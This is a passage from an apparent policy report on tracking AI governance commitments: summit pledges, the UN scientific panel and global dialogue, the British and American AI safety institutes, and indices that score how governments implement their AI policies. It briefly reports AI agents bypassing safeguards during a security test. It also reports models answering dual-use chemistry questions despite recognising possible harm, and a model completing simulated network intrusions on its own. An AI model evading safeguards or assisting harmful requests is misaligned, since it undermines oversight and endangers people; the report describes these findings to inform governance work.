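According to NewsX, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the country had secured more than 250 billion dollars in infrastructure investment commitments during the New Delhi summit. This was the largest number from the event, but it doesn't measure compliance. India will have gained a great deal from hosting the summit if investors deliver, but their pledges create no duty for the other governments that endorsed the declaration. Adding the money to a total for "summit commitments" would mix business deals with promises between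 states.

### How a promise can lapse

The organisers called the first meeting a safety summit, the Paris meeting an action summit and the New Delhi meeting an impact summit. The priorities changed with the names. In Seoul, ministers discussed thresholds for dangerous models at length. In Paris, the signatories turned to access, energy, jobs and public interest projects. No government had to announce that it was abandoning the thresholds, because the deadline passed, a new host chose new subjects, and the next statement did not cover them.

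Governments often have ordinary reasons for letting summit pledges lapse, and they can do so without acting in bad faith or explicitly breaking them. Britain and the United States changed government between the Seoul and Paris summits, and new ministers seldom feel bound by their predecessors' ambitions. A host also gains more attention from launching something new than from checking whether the last summit's pledges were kept.

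Most scoring systems have no good place for such promises. The Toronto rules would give them −1, the same score as an open breach. A tracker that only lists achievements would leave the promise out altogether. It would be better to have a separate category, "lapsed", with a coding rule that requires four things:

- The deadline has passed or, if there was none, the next summit has taken place.
- The coder has searched public sources, asked the responsible ministries and found no sign of delivery.
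- No government has openly withdrawn the promise or acted against it.
- The next summit's text does not renew it.

If the next text renews the promise with a later date, the coder should mark it as postponed. The full scientific report belonged in that category for a few months, because the Seoul ministers looked forward to its publication before the Paris summit. If another instrument now serves the same purpose, the coder should mark the promise as replaced. For example, Stelling and colleagues explain that California now requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks. For some companies, this law replaces part of what they promised voluntarily in Seoul.

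How lapsed promises are counted can change a score a great deal. Suppose governments made ten promises at a summit, kept five, broke one and let four lapse. The Toronto formula then gives three very different scores, depending on how the four are counted.

| Treatment of the four lapsed promises | Score |
|---|---|
| The tracker leaves them out | 83% |
| The tracker scores each as 0 | 70% |
| The tracker scores each as −1 | 50% |

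Any of these could mislead on its own. The simplest solution is to publish the counts, "five kept, one broken, four lapsed", and let readers decide how serious a lapse is. The tracker should record a lapse against the summit text rather than against each signatory, unless the text assigned the task to one government. It should reopen the entry if new evidence appears.

Under this rule, the Seoul plan for thresholds provisionally counts as a lapsed promise. A coder would still have to ask the ministries, and one paper of proposals dated before the Paris summit would be enough to change that classification.

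### The UN panel and dialogue

UN members made a different kind of promise in the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on technology policy. They committed to set up a scientific panel on AI and to start a global dialogue on how to govern it, so observers can check whether each exists. According to Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, the panel came from a recommendation by the secretary-general's advisers.

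On 26 August 2025, the General Assembly passed a resolution that created both and set out their terms of reference and operating rules, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. In February 2026, the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel's 40 members for three years, according to the United Nations. Paraguay and the United States voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

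Newsday reported that an American diplomat, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The Assembly could decide by majority, so her objection did not stop the appointments. This may be the most useful difference between the UN and the summits. A summit promise depends on the next host's interest, but the panel has a mandate until February 2029 regardless of any one government's view. A tracker would mark the promise as kept and separately record that the United States opposed the appointments.

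The panel published a preliminary report in time for the first dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Its members serve in a personal capacity, and the report covers seven areas, according to the United Nations. Bengio, who leads the report from Bletchley Park, also co-chaired this one. The two reports overlap, but the UN panel has a wider task because it must assess the opportunities and effects of AI as well as the risks. In September, the panel warned about AI agents that breached safeguards during a security test involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (International Business Times UK, *UN-Backed AI Panel Warns Safeguards Are 'Unravelling' After Agents Bypassed Test Controls*, 2026).

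Attendance at the dialogue was high, although accounts of it differ. Brookings called it the first international AI forum at which all 193 UN members sat at the same table. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and over 3,000 participants. Probably all 193 members could take part and 163 sent a delegation. A second session is due in New York in May 2027, and Mila, Bengio's research institute in Quebec, expects the panel's next annual report to inform it. Four UN offices and agencies share the secretariat's work, according to the United Nations (2026).

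The UN took nearly two years to get from the compact to a preliminary report, while the Bletchley governments had an interim report from Bengio's team about six months after their summit. A smaller group with a willing host can evidently move faster. The UN's advantage is that its next steps already have dates and people responsible for them.

The UN kept its promise to hold the dialogue, but it is less clear what the dialogue will achieve. Its written result is a summary by the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, of what participants discussed and where their views seemed to converge, and it gives governments no new duties. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) points out that advanced chips and computing power remain concentrated mainly in the United States and China. Two days of talks were unlikely to change that.

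### Where the promises stood in December 2026

| Promise | Deadline | Present stage | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park: an international scientific report | Before the next summit, in May 2024 | Kept, first with an interim version; full reports in January 2025 and February 2026 | Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources; Bengio and colleagues |
| Seoul, ministers: an ambition to propose thresholds for severe risk | Before the Paris summit, in February 2025 | Provisionally lapsed | Signed text from the AI Seoul Summit; no thresholds in the Paris statement |
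| Seoul, companies: safety frameworks | Before the Paris summit, in February 2025 | Partly kept; 12 of 20 signatories had a framework by December 2025 | METR |
| Paris: a platform for public interest AI | None; already launched | Launched; payments unconfirmed | Deccan Chronicle |
| Paris: an observatory on AI and energy | 10 April 2025 | Assigned to the IEA; opening unconfirmed | Climate Action |
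| New Delhi: a shared collection of tools and benchmarks | None | Noted by governments; participation is voluntary | Text of the declaration |
| UN: a scientific panel | An annual report | Operating; preliminary report published in July 2026 | United Nations |
| UN: a global dialogue | First session in July 2026 | First session held; the second is due in May 2027 | CADE; United Nations |

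## National AI safety institutes and their international network

At the Seoul summit, leaders of ten countries and the EU also signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety, mainly through safety institutes, which are public bodies set up to test and study advanced AI systems. An institute is harder to fake than a declaration because it needs funding, staff and output, which outsiders can usually measure.

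According to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, the statement set no specific goals and only listed things that cooperation "may include", such as sharing research and developing tests together. A government could meet its commitment with a tiny institute, so a tracker has to record how large each institute is and whether it lasts.

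### What governments have built

Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes at Bletchley Park. Japan, Singapore and the EU followed in early 2024, and South Korea and Canada announced theirs later that year. The table's figure for the American budget, $10 million a year, comes from *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The story puts this at about one-eighth of the British budget, which implies roughly $80 million for Britain. A dash marks a blank entry and does not mean that a government has nothing to report.

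| Government | Set up | Budget | Legal basis and power to require access to models | Published work | Present name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | November 2023 | About $80 million a year; a further £120 million promised | No known power; access is voluntary | Tests of American and Chinese models | AI Security Institute |
| United States | November 2023 | $10 million a year | No founding statute as of July 2026; access is voluntary | Tests, recently of Chinese models; guidance | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence |
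| EU | Early 2024 | – | AI Act; can require access | – | AI Office |
| Japan | Early 2024 | – | – | A framework for responding to AI incidents | AI Safety Institute (May 2026) |
| Singapore | Early 2024 | – | – | Helped lead the first joint test | AI Safety Institute (2024) |
| South Korea | Announced May 2024 | $1.8 million a year pledged for one research programme | – | – | AI Safety Institute (2024) |
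| Canada | Announced 2024 | – | – | – | AI Safety Institute (2024) |
| Kenya | In the network since 2024; no institute in CSIS's timeline | – | – | – | – |
| India | Outside the network in December 2025 | – | – | – | – |

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the EU's AI Office can in some circumstances demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it. The British and American bodies lack this power.

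The table does not include staff numbers. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) puts the institutes' staff at a few dozen people each and their average budget at $10 million. That average is hard to reconcile with Britain's budget. Ten institutes averaging $10 million would have $100 million in total. Britain and the United States already account for about $90 million, which leaves little more than $1 million for each of the others. The $10 million may describe a typical institute, or it may come from an earlier year.

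### Britain: a new name and more money

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers wanted it to concentrate on security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and not to work on bias or free speech.

The institute has kept publishing test results since then, including some for leading American models. Digital Today, a South Korean news site, reports that the institute tested the hacking skills of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two ways. The first was a series of exercises in finding and exploiting flaws. On the hardest set, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time on average, compared with 68.6% for Anthropic's Mythos. GPT-5.5 took under 11 minutes to finish one task that the institute thought might take a human expert about 12 hours.

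The second was a simulated company network, which the model had to break into in 32 stages. GPT-5.5 completed the attack on its own in two of ten attempts. No model completed a separate simulation of industrial control systems. In July 2026 the institute, which still abbreviates its name as UK AISI, published results from similar tests of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

In October 2026 the UK government promised the institute another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. How much this adds to the institute's annual budget depends on how long the money has to last. If the Associated Press comparison is right, the present budget is about £60 million a year, so spending the new money in one year would triple it, while spreading it over four years would raise it by half.

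The institute has more money, but no British law appears to require developers to hand over their models. It therefore tests the models that companies choose to share and those that anyone can download. A company could refuse to share a model, or share it too late for proper testing, without breaking the law. The institute has reached the last stage of implementation, use in practice, though it has no legal force.

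### The United States: three names and no permanent head

The American institute has been renamed twice. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to NIST, the standards agency that houses it. By late October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

Its purpose has also changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still lists testing models for risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons among the centre's tasks. But the centre must also assess competition between countries and "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. In March 2026 a presentation by NIST (2026) put AI adoption throughout the American economy first among the centre's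 five focus areas. Two were about security, and none used the word "safety".

The second renaming is much weaker evidence of a change in purpose, because any office with "AI" in its title faced the same renaming. President Trump had ordered the whole executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026).

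The centre also lost two directors in four months. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, according to Stanciuc's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head, and in November the centre still had no permanent director.

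Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the government had also recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics could shape the centre's findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money.

The evidence from the centre's funding is more mixed than the evidence from the resignations. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026) shows that the centre received $10 million in each of three financial years. The wording for 2026, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, is "up to $10,000,000", so the centre could receive less. Yet for 2027 the administration asked Congress to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million. According to a NIST budget presentation (2026), the extra money would speed up innovation and the worldwide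 adoption of American AI.

In June 2026 the US House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would write the centre into law and give it $20 million a year. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million, and the committee's senior Democrat said she would have supported that amount. If enacted, the bill would make it harder for a later government to close the centre.

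### What the American centre still publishes

In June 2026 the Trump administration told the centre to stop publishing reports on the models it reviewed. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relies on a Wall Street Journal story with unnamed sources, describes this as a pause while officials carry out a new executive order. Five months later the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

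On 17 July, NIST (2026) released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, by its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Later that month, NIST published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test of another Chinese model. CAISI's publication list also includes an item on GLM-5.3, which came out in August, and guidance on handling incidents while training and testing AI. In December, NIST was inviting comments on a draft about measuring how much AI adds to what its users can do.

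The most recent evaluations of American models on the list are two joint tests with the British institute from late 2024, one of an Anthropic model and one of an OpenAI model. Every later evaluation that names a developer is of a Chinese company's model, with American models used mainly for comparison. The gap in evaluations of American models therefore opened about 18 months before the June 2026 instruction. A tracker would miss this if it counted publications without recording their subjects, or if it dated the centre's silence from June 2026.

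The centre's reports on Chinese models have also become narrower. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, still covered censorship. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained to the commerce secretary that the centre no longer reported on it, although the administration's own AI plan had told the centre to study the subject. The plan asked the centre to publish its evaluations "as appropriate", so withholding them may not have broken the plan. Stopping the tests themselves would be harder to defend, and Khanna asked whether the centre would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship.

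### The network from Seoul to San Diego

Gina Raimondo, then the American commerce secretary, launched the international network of AI safety institutes at the Seoul summit. Germany and Italy signed its founding statement but did not become initial members, while Kenya became an initial member without having signed. A tracker that copied its list of members from the statement would get all three countries wrong.

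The ten members first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. According to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, they agreed to work together on research, testing methods, common ways of interpreting test results, and the inclusion of other countries. They also agreed on six qualities of a good risk assessment, including transparency and reproducibility.

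Governments and foundations pledged "more than $11 million" for research on synthetic content, such as fake images made with AI. That total includes only one year of South Korea's pledge of $1.8 million a year for four years. With all four years, the sum is about $16.7 million. Foundations and an industry-backed fund supplied $4.25 million of the original total, so only about $7 million came from governments.

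The American share, $3.8 million, was for a wider programme on AI in developing countries that included research on synthetic content. It was to come through the aid agency USAID, which the Trump administration dismantled the following year. Anyone scoring this pledge would need to find out how much USAID had paid by then.

The members also reported on their first joint test, led by experts from the United States, Britain and Singapore. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether it made things up when answering from a given text. They found that small differences in method could change the results, which matters because governments cannot compare their results until they test in the same way. But the test demanded little of anyone, because Meta had already made the model available for download and the three topics did not include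 dangerous abilities. The members meant it as a pilot for broader tests before the Paris summit.

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the network's changing priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain became the network's coordinator, and the membership was the same as in 2024.

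The network has since produced NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, a set of agreed practices and open questions for automated tests. Some observers also credit it with other people's work. Galdon Clavell and Magaard, for example, call the International AI Safety Report the network's first report, although the countries at Bletchley Park had agreed to support the report before the network existed.

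### Retreat, or a narrower job?

The network dropped "safety" from its name after other bodies had done so (Hersey and Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*). One reading is that governments were backing away from their commitments. They set up the institutes because they were worried about dangerous AI, and a body that measures AI need not treat any result as a reason to act. Stanciuc calls the first American renaming more than cosmetic, since it came alongside a wider effort to loosen federal oversight. The renamed American centre's task of opposing foreign regulation also supports this reading, because nobody gave the institutes that job at Seoul.

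The other reading is that the name changed but the institutes kept doing the same work. Governments that disagree about regulation can still agree on how to measure whether a model can break into a computer network. A technical body may also be easier to defend after an election than one associated with the previous government's view of AI. All ten members stayed in the network after the American government changed, and American and British testers were still publishing together in July 2026. If the members had insisted on the old name, the United States might have left.

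Galdon Clavell and Magaard would probably say the institutes' job was too narrow from the start. They argue that the institutes study future dangers from the most advanced models and do nothing about systems already in use, such as the software governments use to assess welfare claims. This is somewhat overstated, because Japan AISI has published a framework for containing AI incidents and, according to its slides, its staff told a NIST workshop in May 2026 that critical risks arise while systems are operating. But such guidance falls far short of inspecting the systems, and renaming the institutes has not brought them any closer to doing that.

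Britain's institute has a narrower job than before, but it works in public and its budget is growing, so it is hard to call the change a retreat. The American centre is still active and may soon have more money, but it has become less open about American models and less independent of the White House. That is a real retreat for a country with most of the leading developers. The network's new name matters less than either change because its work was mostly about measurement from the beginning.

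### How to score a body that keeps changing

The United States still complies with the Seoul statement because it has a public testing body, belongs to the network and has published a joint test with a partner. The statement is loosely worded and does not require the country to test American models in public or protect the testing body's director. A compliance score based only on the statement would therefore stay the same through the changes of 2026, however much they mattered.

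A tracker could keep the compliance score and record changes to an institute separately. It should treat a renamed institute as the same body if most of its staff, budget and main tasks carry over. A name change alone should never raise or lower the score. The coder can then record each of the other changes with its date.

| What the coder records | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Same body as in 2023? | Yes, renamed once | Yes, renamed twice |
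| Purpose | Narrowed to security | Partly shifted to adoption and competition |
| Budget | Rising, if the promised money arrives | Flat for three years; increase requested |
| Head | Interim in December 2025 | Acting since July 2026 |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Latest published test of an American model | 2026 | 2024 |
| Latest published test of a Chinese model | 2026 | 2026 |

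Britain's institute also had only an interim director when it became the network's coordinator, so the lack of a permanent director is weak evidence by itself. The row on American models is better evidence of the difference between the two bodies.

The coder should also save old versions of web pages, because later versions can misstate events or omit them. NIST now says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation founded the network in November 2024, but the center did not have that name until June 2025. According to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed part of a page about its testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and did not explain why.

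Tracking the testing as well as the institute also helps, because governments can move testing elsewhere. In July 2026 NIST launched a separate programme that grades AI models on unpublished data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). If the centre closed and this programme took over all its tests, a tracker that followed only institutes would record a failure even though the testing continued. The same tracker could miss a real loss if the centre kept its name and budget but its most important tests moved to another agency.

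A finer scale could describe how well an institute works, not only whether it exists. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rates six ways of governing AI, including the British institute, as strong, adequate, strained or failing on each of six criteria. One criterion is whether somebody outside the developer has enough authority to correct or halt an AI system, which would separate institutes with legal powers from those without.

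Rost made all the ratings himself and warns that other analysts could reasonably disagree, especially about the line between "adequate" and "strained". Trackers who use the scale should therefore measure how well their coders agree.

### When the tests are secret

A state's commitment to test AI models is harder to score when the tests are secret than when its institute is renamed. According to Budd (2026), a Republican senator, the executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June tells the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for testing what advanced models can do in cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. The government could therefore test more models while the public sees fewer results.

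Budd supported the security work but asked the White House to let the centre publish its research where possible. Some secrecy is justified because a full account of how a model broke into a network could help an attacker. CSIS compares the institutes to the American agency that crash-tests cars and publishes star ratings, but that agency does not face the same risk because its tests do not teach anyone how to cause a crash.

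Test questions also lose their value once models have seen them in training. Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests, kept the data private when it developed a chemistry test called DualChem with the centre. It published the main results, which appear in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale tested about 30 advanced models on 600 questions about chemistry that people could use for good or harm. The models were generally right about half the time, and the best about 67% of the time. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use.

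The British institute similarly publishes how often a model's attacks succeed. Governments can therefore keep dangerous details secret and still publish a summary. (A tracker should credit the centre for helping to build DualChem, but list Scale as the publisher. Otherwise a company's openness would hide the government's silence.)

When a government publishes no summary of its testing, the coder should enter "unknown". Under the Toronto groups' rule, a government scores −1 when analysts find nothing, which would treat a secret test as no test. An official's statement that testing is under way doesn't justify full marks either. The tracker should leave unknowns out of the average but publish their number beside it, because otherwise a government could improve its score by classifying its failures.

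Coders can still look for indirect evidence of testing, though it does not show whether the tests were any good. Budgets and job advertisements show whether a testing team exists. A foreign partner or the developer may confirm that a test took place, as the British institute did for Kimi K3.

Legislators could in principle examine secret work on the public's behalf, but they depend on officials to answer them. In October 2026 Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote that the Commerce Department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years (House Science Committee Democrats, *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests*, 2026). Her letter concerned the department as a whole and does not show that officials are hiding AI tests, but it does show that people tracking AI commitments cannot count on Congress to find out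 whether they are.

NIST has said that the centre completed more than 40 evaluations, according to *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing*, published by the online news digest Signal and Syntax. The centre's publication list shows about seven evaluations of named models, even including those from the summer of 2026, so the public has probably seen fewer than one in five, though NIST may count evaluations differently. Each institute could publish yearly figures for how many evaluations it completed, how many models it tested before release, and how often the developer fixed something as a result. These figures would be of little use to an attacker, and they would let a tracker distinguish a busy secret programme from an idle one.

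## Country indices that score implementation

Most governments have no AI safety institute to track, so researchers have built indices to compare more countries. They answer the same questions about each country and look for evidence that its government acted on its laws and strategies. The broadest index is the Global Index on Responsible AI, whose second edition covers 135 countries and jurisdictions. Its publisher, the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa, planned to launch it in July 2026, alongside the UN's dialogue in Geneva. In November 2026, the Beijing-based World Internet Conference published a narrower assessment of how ready 24 countries are to handle the risks of the most advanced AI.

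Both indices score countries on whether they have rules on a topic, such as children's rights or incident reporting, and on what their governments have done about it. Because the scores are not tied to particular summit promises, researchers can compare governments that never signed the same text. However, a low score does not show that a government broke a promise, since it may never have made one on that topic.

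### Evidence from local researchers

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 68,138 data points collected by a network of more than 160 people. Researchers in each country worked through up to 382 questions, many of which apply only if the country has a relevant policy. They found 376 frameworks (laws, policies, strategies and guidelines) and 828 government-led initiatives.

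The evidence had to be public and covers November 2023 to September 2025, so the newest of it was nine months old by the planned launch. Anything South Korea's government has done under its AI Basic Act since the law took effect in January 2026 cannot be counted until the next edition.

Like the OECD's contact points, local researchers can read the original documents. But the instructions and the reviewers' comments are in English, so a reviewer who cannot read a Kyrgyz decree probably depends on the researcher's account of it.

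Three sets of people check each submission. A country coordinator or regional supervisor looks for gaps. A global reviewer then examines the evidence and the coding decisions, and can send the questionnaire back several times. Finally, a central team looks for inconsistencies between countries. This is more checking than the Toronto groups describe, and the researchers also archive the web pages they rely on. But the methodology gives no figure for coder agreement, and the review process does not measure it because reviewers can see the original researcher's decisions.

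The Canadian and British governments helped pay for the index, which scores both countries. Governments had no say in which countries the index included.

### How a law or strategy earns points

The index covers 17 policy topics, from gender equality to public procurement. A country can earn up to 22 points on each, and the statisticians convert these points to a scale of 0 to 100. The scoring rules are in a separate methodology with the same main title, Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026), *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*.

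| What earns points on a topic | Maximum |
|---|---|
| The type of document and its legal force | 12 |
| Rules that apply across sectors | 1 |
| Consultation with outside groups | 1 |
| A responsible body, a plan, a budget and monitoring | 1 |
| Coverage of the topic's main elements | 1 |
| Government-led initiatives, at 2 points each | 6 |
| Total | 22 |

The 12 points depend mostly on the type of document. A guideline earns 7 and a draft earns 1. Where a type of document can be binding or non-binding, the binding version earns only one more point.

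In a national strategy, the responsible body, plan, budget and monitoring are worth a quarter of a point each. For laws, researchers record only the body and the monitoring, at half a point each. For guidelines and drafts, they record none of the four. The index therefore gives very little weight to whether anybody is responsible for the work or has money to do it, although it collects evidence on most stages of implementation.

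A framework also loses 10% of its points if it exempts defence and security. On most topics, a country's only framework loses half its points if it covers just the state or just private actors.

When two frameworks cover a topic, the index averages their scores, on the assumption that they complement each other. As a result, a government can lose points by issuing a guideline on a topic its laws already cover. A law with full marks earns 16 points and a guideline earns at most 9, so adding the guideline could lower the government's framework score from 16 to 12.5.

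The last six points are for implementation, which the index measures by counting initiatives. An initiative is any programme, project, institution or activity that a national government designs, funds or requires, such as an audit, a public register of algorithms, an oversight body or a training course. The index counts up to three per framework and does not grade them. One workshop therefore earns as many points as an independent regulator, and eight times as many as including a budget in a strategy.

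Initiatives count even if the country has no framework on the topic. Three workshops would earn 6 of the 22 points, or 27 on the 0–100 scale. A perfect law that nobody applied would earn 16 points, or 73. The index therefore shows whether a government has rules better than it shows whether the government applies them.

### What the total score mixes together

The policy topics make up 60% of a country's total score. Civil society groups' work and their access to policymaking make up 10%. The other 30% comes from existing statistics on general conditions, including the rule of law, the price of mobile devices and the share of electricity from low-carbon sources. Like the OECD's index, the total mixes what a government did about AI with national conditions that don't depend on its AI policy.

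| Country | Rank | AI policy | Civil society | General conditions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 38 | 51 | 27 | 42 | 46 |
| New Zealand | 39 | 30 | 25 | 84 | 46 |
| South Africa | 77 | 11 | 44 | 63 | 30 |
| Libya | 78 | 32 | 3 | 33 | 29 |

Nigeria and New Zealand have almost the same total, but Nigeria's AI policy score is much higher. Libya ranks one place below South Africa overall, even though its policy score is nearly three times as high. Tracking commitments therefore calls for the policy score rather than the total.

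The ranks are also imprecise. In a statistical audit, about a third of countries moved more than ten places when the auditors tried other reasonable ways of combining the data. South Africa could plausibly rank anywhere from 48th to 79th. The audit may not have been fully independent, although Adeleke and colleagues call it that. One of the methodology's co-authors is thanked in the main report for reviewing the statistics.

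### The penalty for unacceptable uses

A government can pass good laws for companies and still use AI against its own citizens. The index therefore reduces a country's total if researchers find credible public evidence that the government used AI in any of seven unacceptable ways:

- biometric surveillance
- misuse in policing or criminal justice
- social scoring
- cyberattacks
- disinformation or influence operations
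- weapons or armed conflict
- discriminatory public services

Researchers can record one case of each kind per country. A country keeps 96% of its score with one recorded case, 93% with two, 91% with three, and 90% with four or more. Researchers found cases in 35 countries, including Belarus, Myanmar, Germany and Japan.

The Netherlands lost the most from the penalty, falling from 77.2, the average of its published scores, to 69.5. Without the penalty it would have ranked first, ahead of France and Norway, instead of fifth. The drop is exactly what four recorded cases would produce. Myanmar, with one recorded case, lost half a point.

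That comparison shows two problems with the penalty. The penalty is a percentage of the score, so countries that score well lose more points for the same conduct. It also ignores how serious each case was. A government that used AI in all seven ways would lose 10% of its score, a mild penalty for conduct that the index calls unacceptable.

Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may not reflect the scale or severity of misuse, and that open countries may lose more points because their misuse is easier to discover. They reply that the variety among the 35 countries shows that researchers can find evidence of misuse under very different governments. That is a good reason to keep collecting the evidence, but readers would learn more from a list of cases published beside the score than from a deduction of a few points.

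### What the 55% is a percentage of

The average total score is about 35 out of 100. Norway has the highest, 75, and South Sudan the lowest, 4. Nearly every government shows some commitment to responsible AI (128 of 135 according to the main text, 126 according to one of the forewords). "Commitment" is used loosely here, because only 104 countries have adopted a framework on any of the 17 topics. The rest presumably count because they have a draft or have run some activity, such as a training course.

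The best-known result is that researchers found evidence of implementation in 55% of cases with an active framework, where a case is one country on one topic. With 135 countries and 17 topics, there are 2,295 possible cases, and countries have an adopted framework in 963 of them (42%). Researchers found at least one government-led initiative linked to the framework in about 530 of those 963 cases and none in the other 430 or so.

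The 55% is a share of cases, not of countries, laws or promises. A single workshop is enough for a case to count, so the figure does not mean that governments carried out 55% of what their frameworks require. The 530 cases that count are 23% of all 2,295.

EU law counts as a framework for each EU member on ten topics, so a single framework could account for about 200 of the 963 cases. But the researchers looked for implementation only at the national level. If the EU's AI Office investigated a company under the AI Act, that would apparently not count as implementation for any member state.

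The kinds of activity matter more than the 55% figure. Governments in 70 countries supported their frameworks with training courses or workshops, but only 28 countries had an independent oversight body, 22 had systems for monitoring and evaluation, and 16 had an advisory process that included outside groups. Counting only oversight, audits and enforcement would probably give a figure far below 55%.

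Implementation also varies by topic. Of the 55 countries with a framework on children's rights and AI, 27 showed some evidence of implementation. Of the 55 with a framework on gender equality, 24 did.

In the Global South, which this index defines as the economies the UN classes as developing, the 55% falls to 45%. These countries have adopted new frameworks quickly. Between the 2024 and 2026 editions, the average number of topics covered rose from 2.5 to 4.7 in the Global South and from 8.2 to 11.1 in richer countries. If governments adopt policies faster than they can start work on them, the implementation rate could stay low even as they do more work. Total scores cannot show the trend because the scoring method changed between editions.

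### The World Internet Conference's readiness assessment

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) covers the most capable AI systems but excludes military uses. The leaders of the programme behind it are Zeng Yi, of Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge. The eleven members of the writing group work for the conference or for Chinese research institutions. The many contributors include Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba Cloud, the British Standards Institution and the French group SaferAI.

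China is one of the 24 countries assessed, so readers may wonder whether the Chinese writers favoured it. The assessment gives no overall scores or ranks, which leaves less to manipulate, and its appendix has detailed rules that let outsiders repeat the work. The choice of questions can still favour one style of government. For example, a country needs a public scheme for registering AI systems to do well on tracking them, so a government that relies on courts and liability law would do worse.

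The assessment has six dimensions, divided into 22 indicators and then into 130 yes-or-no questions. For most facts, such as whether a law exists, the cutoff is 31 August 2026. Evidence of action, such as an investigation or an emergency exercise, must date from January 2024 or later.

The coders do not add up the answers. They give each indicator one of five tiers, from S at the top to D at the bottom, according to which combination of facts they find. These are the rules for incident reporting:

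| Tier | What coders must find |
|---|---|
| S | Everything in tier A, arrangements for sharing information, and either coverage of near misses or an official response to an incident listed in a public database |
| A | An official channel for reporting AI incidents, a legal duty to report them, and a record of the authorities handling one |
| B | A channel, a duty or sharing arrangements; or both a record of handling and an official response |
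| C | A record of handling or an official response |
| D | None of these |

The World Internet Conference describes tiers S and A as "relatively stable arrangements". Six of the 24 countries reached these tiers for incident reporting, five for controlling how companies deploy risky systems, and seven for sharing information about risks across borders and holding joint exercises. Countries did best at setting technical standards, where 16 reached S or A.

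To reach tier A for incident reporting, a country must have a law and its authorities must have handled a real incident. This is a better test of implementation than the Global Index, where an unused law can earn 73 out of 100. But a country with a good law, a working channel and no incidents so far gets a B, the same as a country with only a channel.

Tier A is easier to reach on other indicators. For technical standards, a country can reach it by publishing a national standard, joining the international committee on AI standards and having a plan for further standards. This is partly why 16 countries reach tier A for standards and only six do for incidents. Governments may well be better at writing standards than at handling incidents, but the difference is smaller than these counts suggest.

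The two indices also differ in what they accept as evidence.

| | Global Index | World Internet Conference |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 135 | 24 |
| Latest evidence | September 2025 | August 2026 |
| State and provincial rules | Do not count | Can count |
| General data-protection laws | Can count if they cover automated decisions | Do not count unless they mention AI |
| What companies do | Does not count | Counts for some indicators |
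| Result | A score and a rank | A tier for each indicator |

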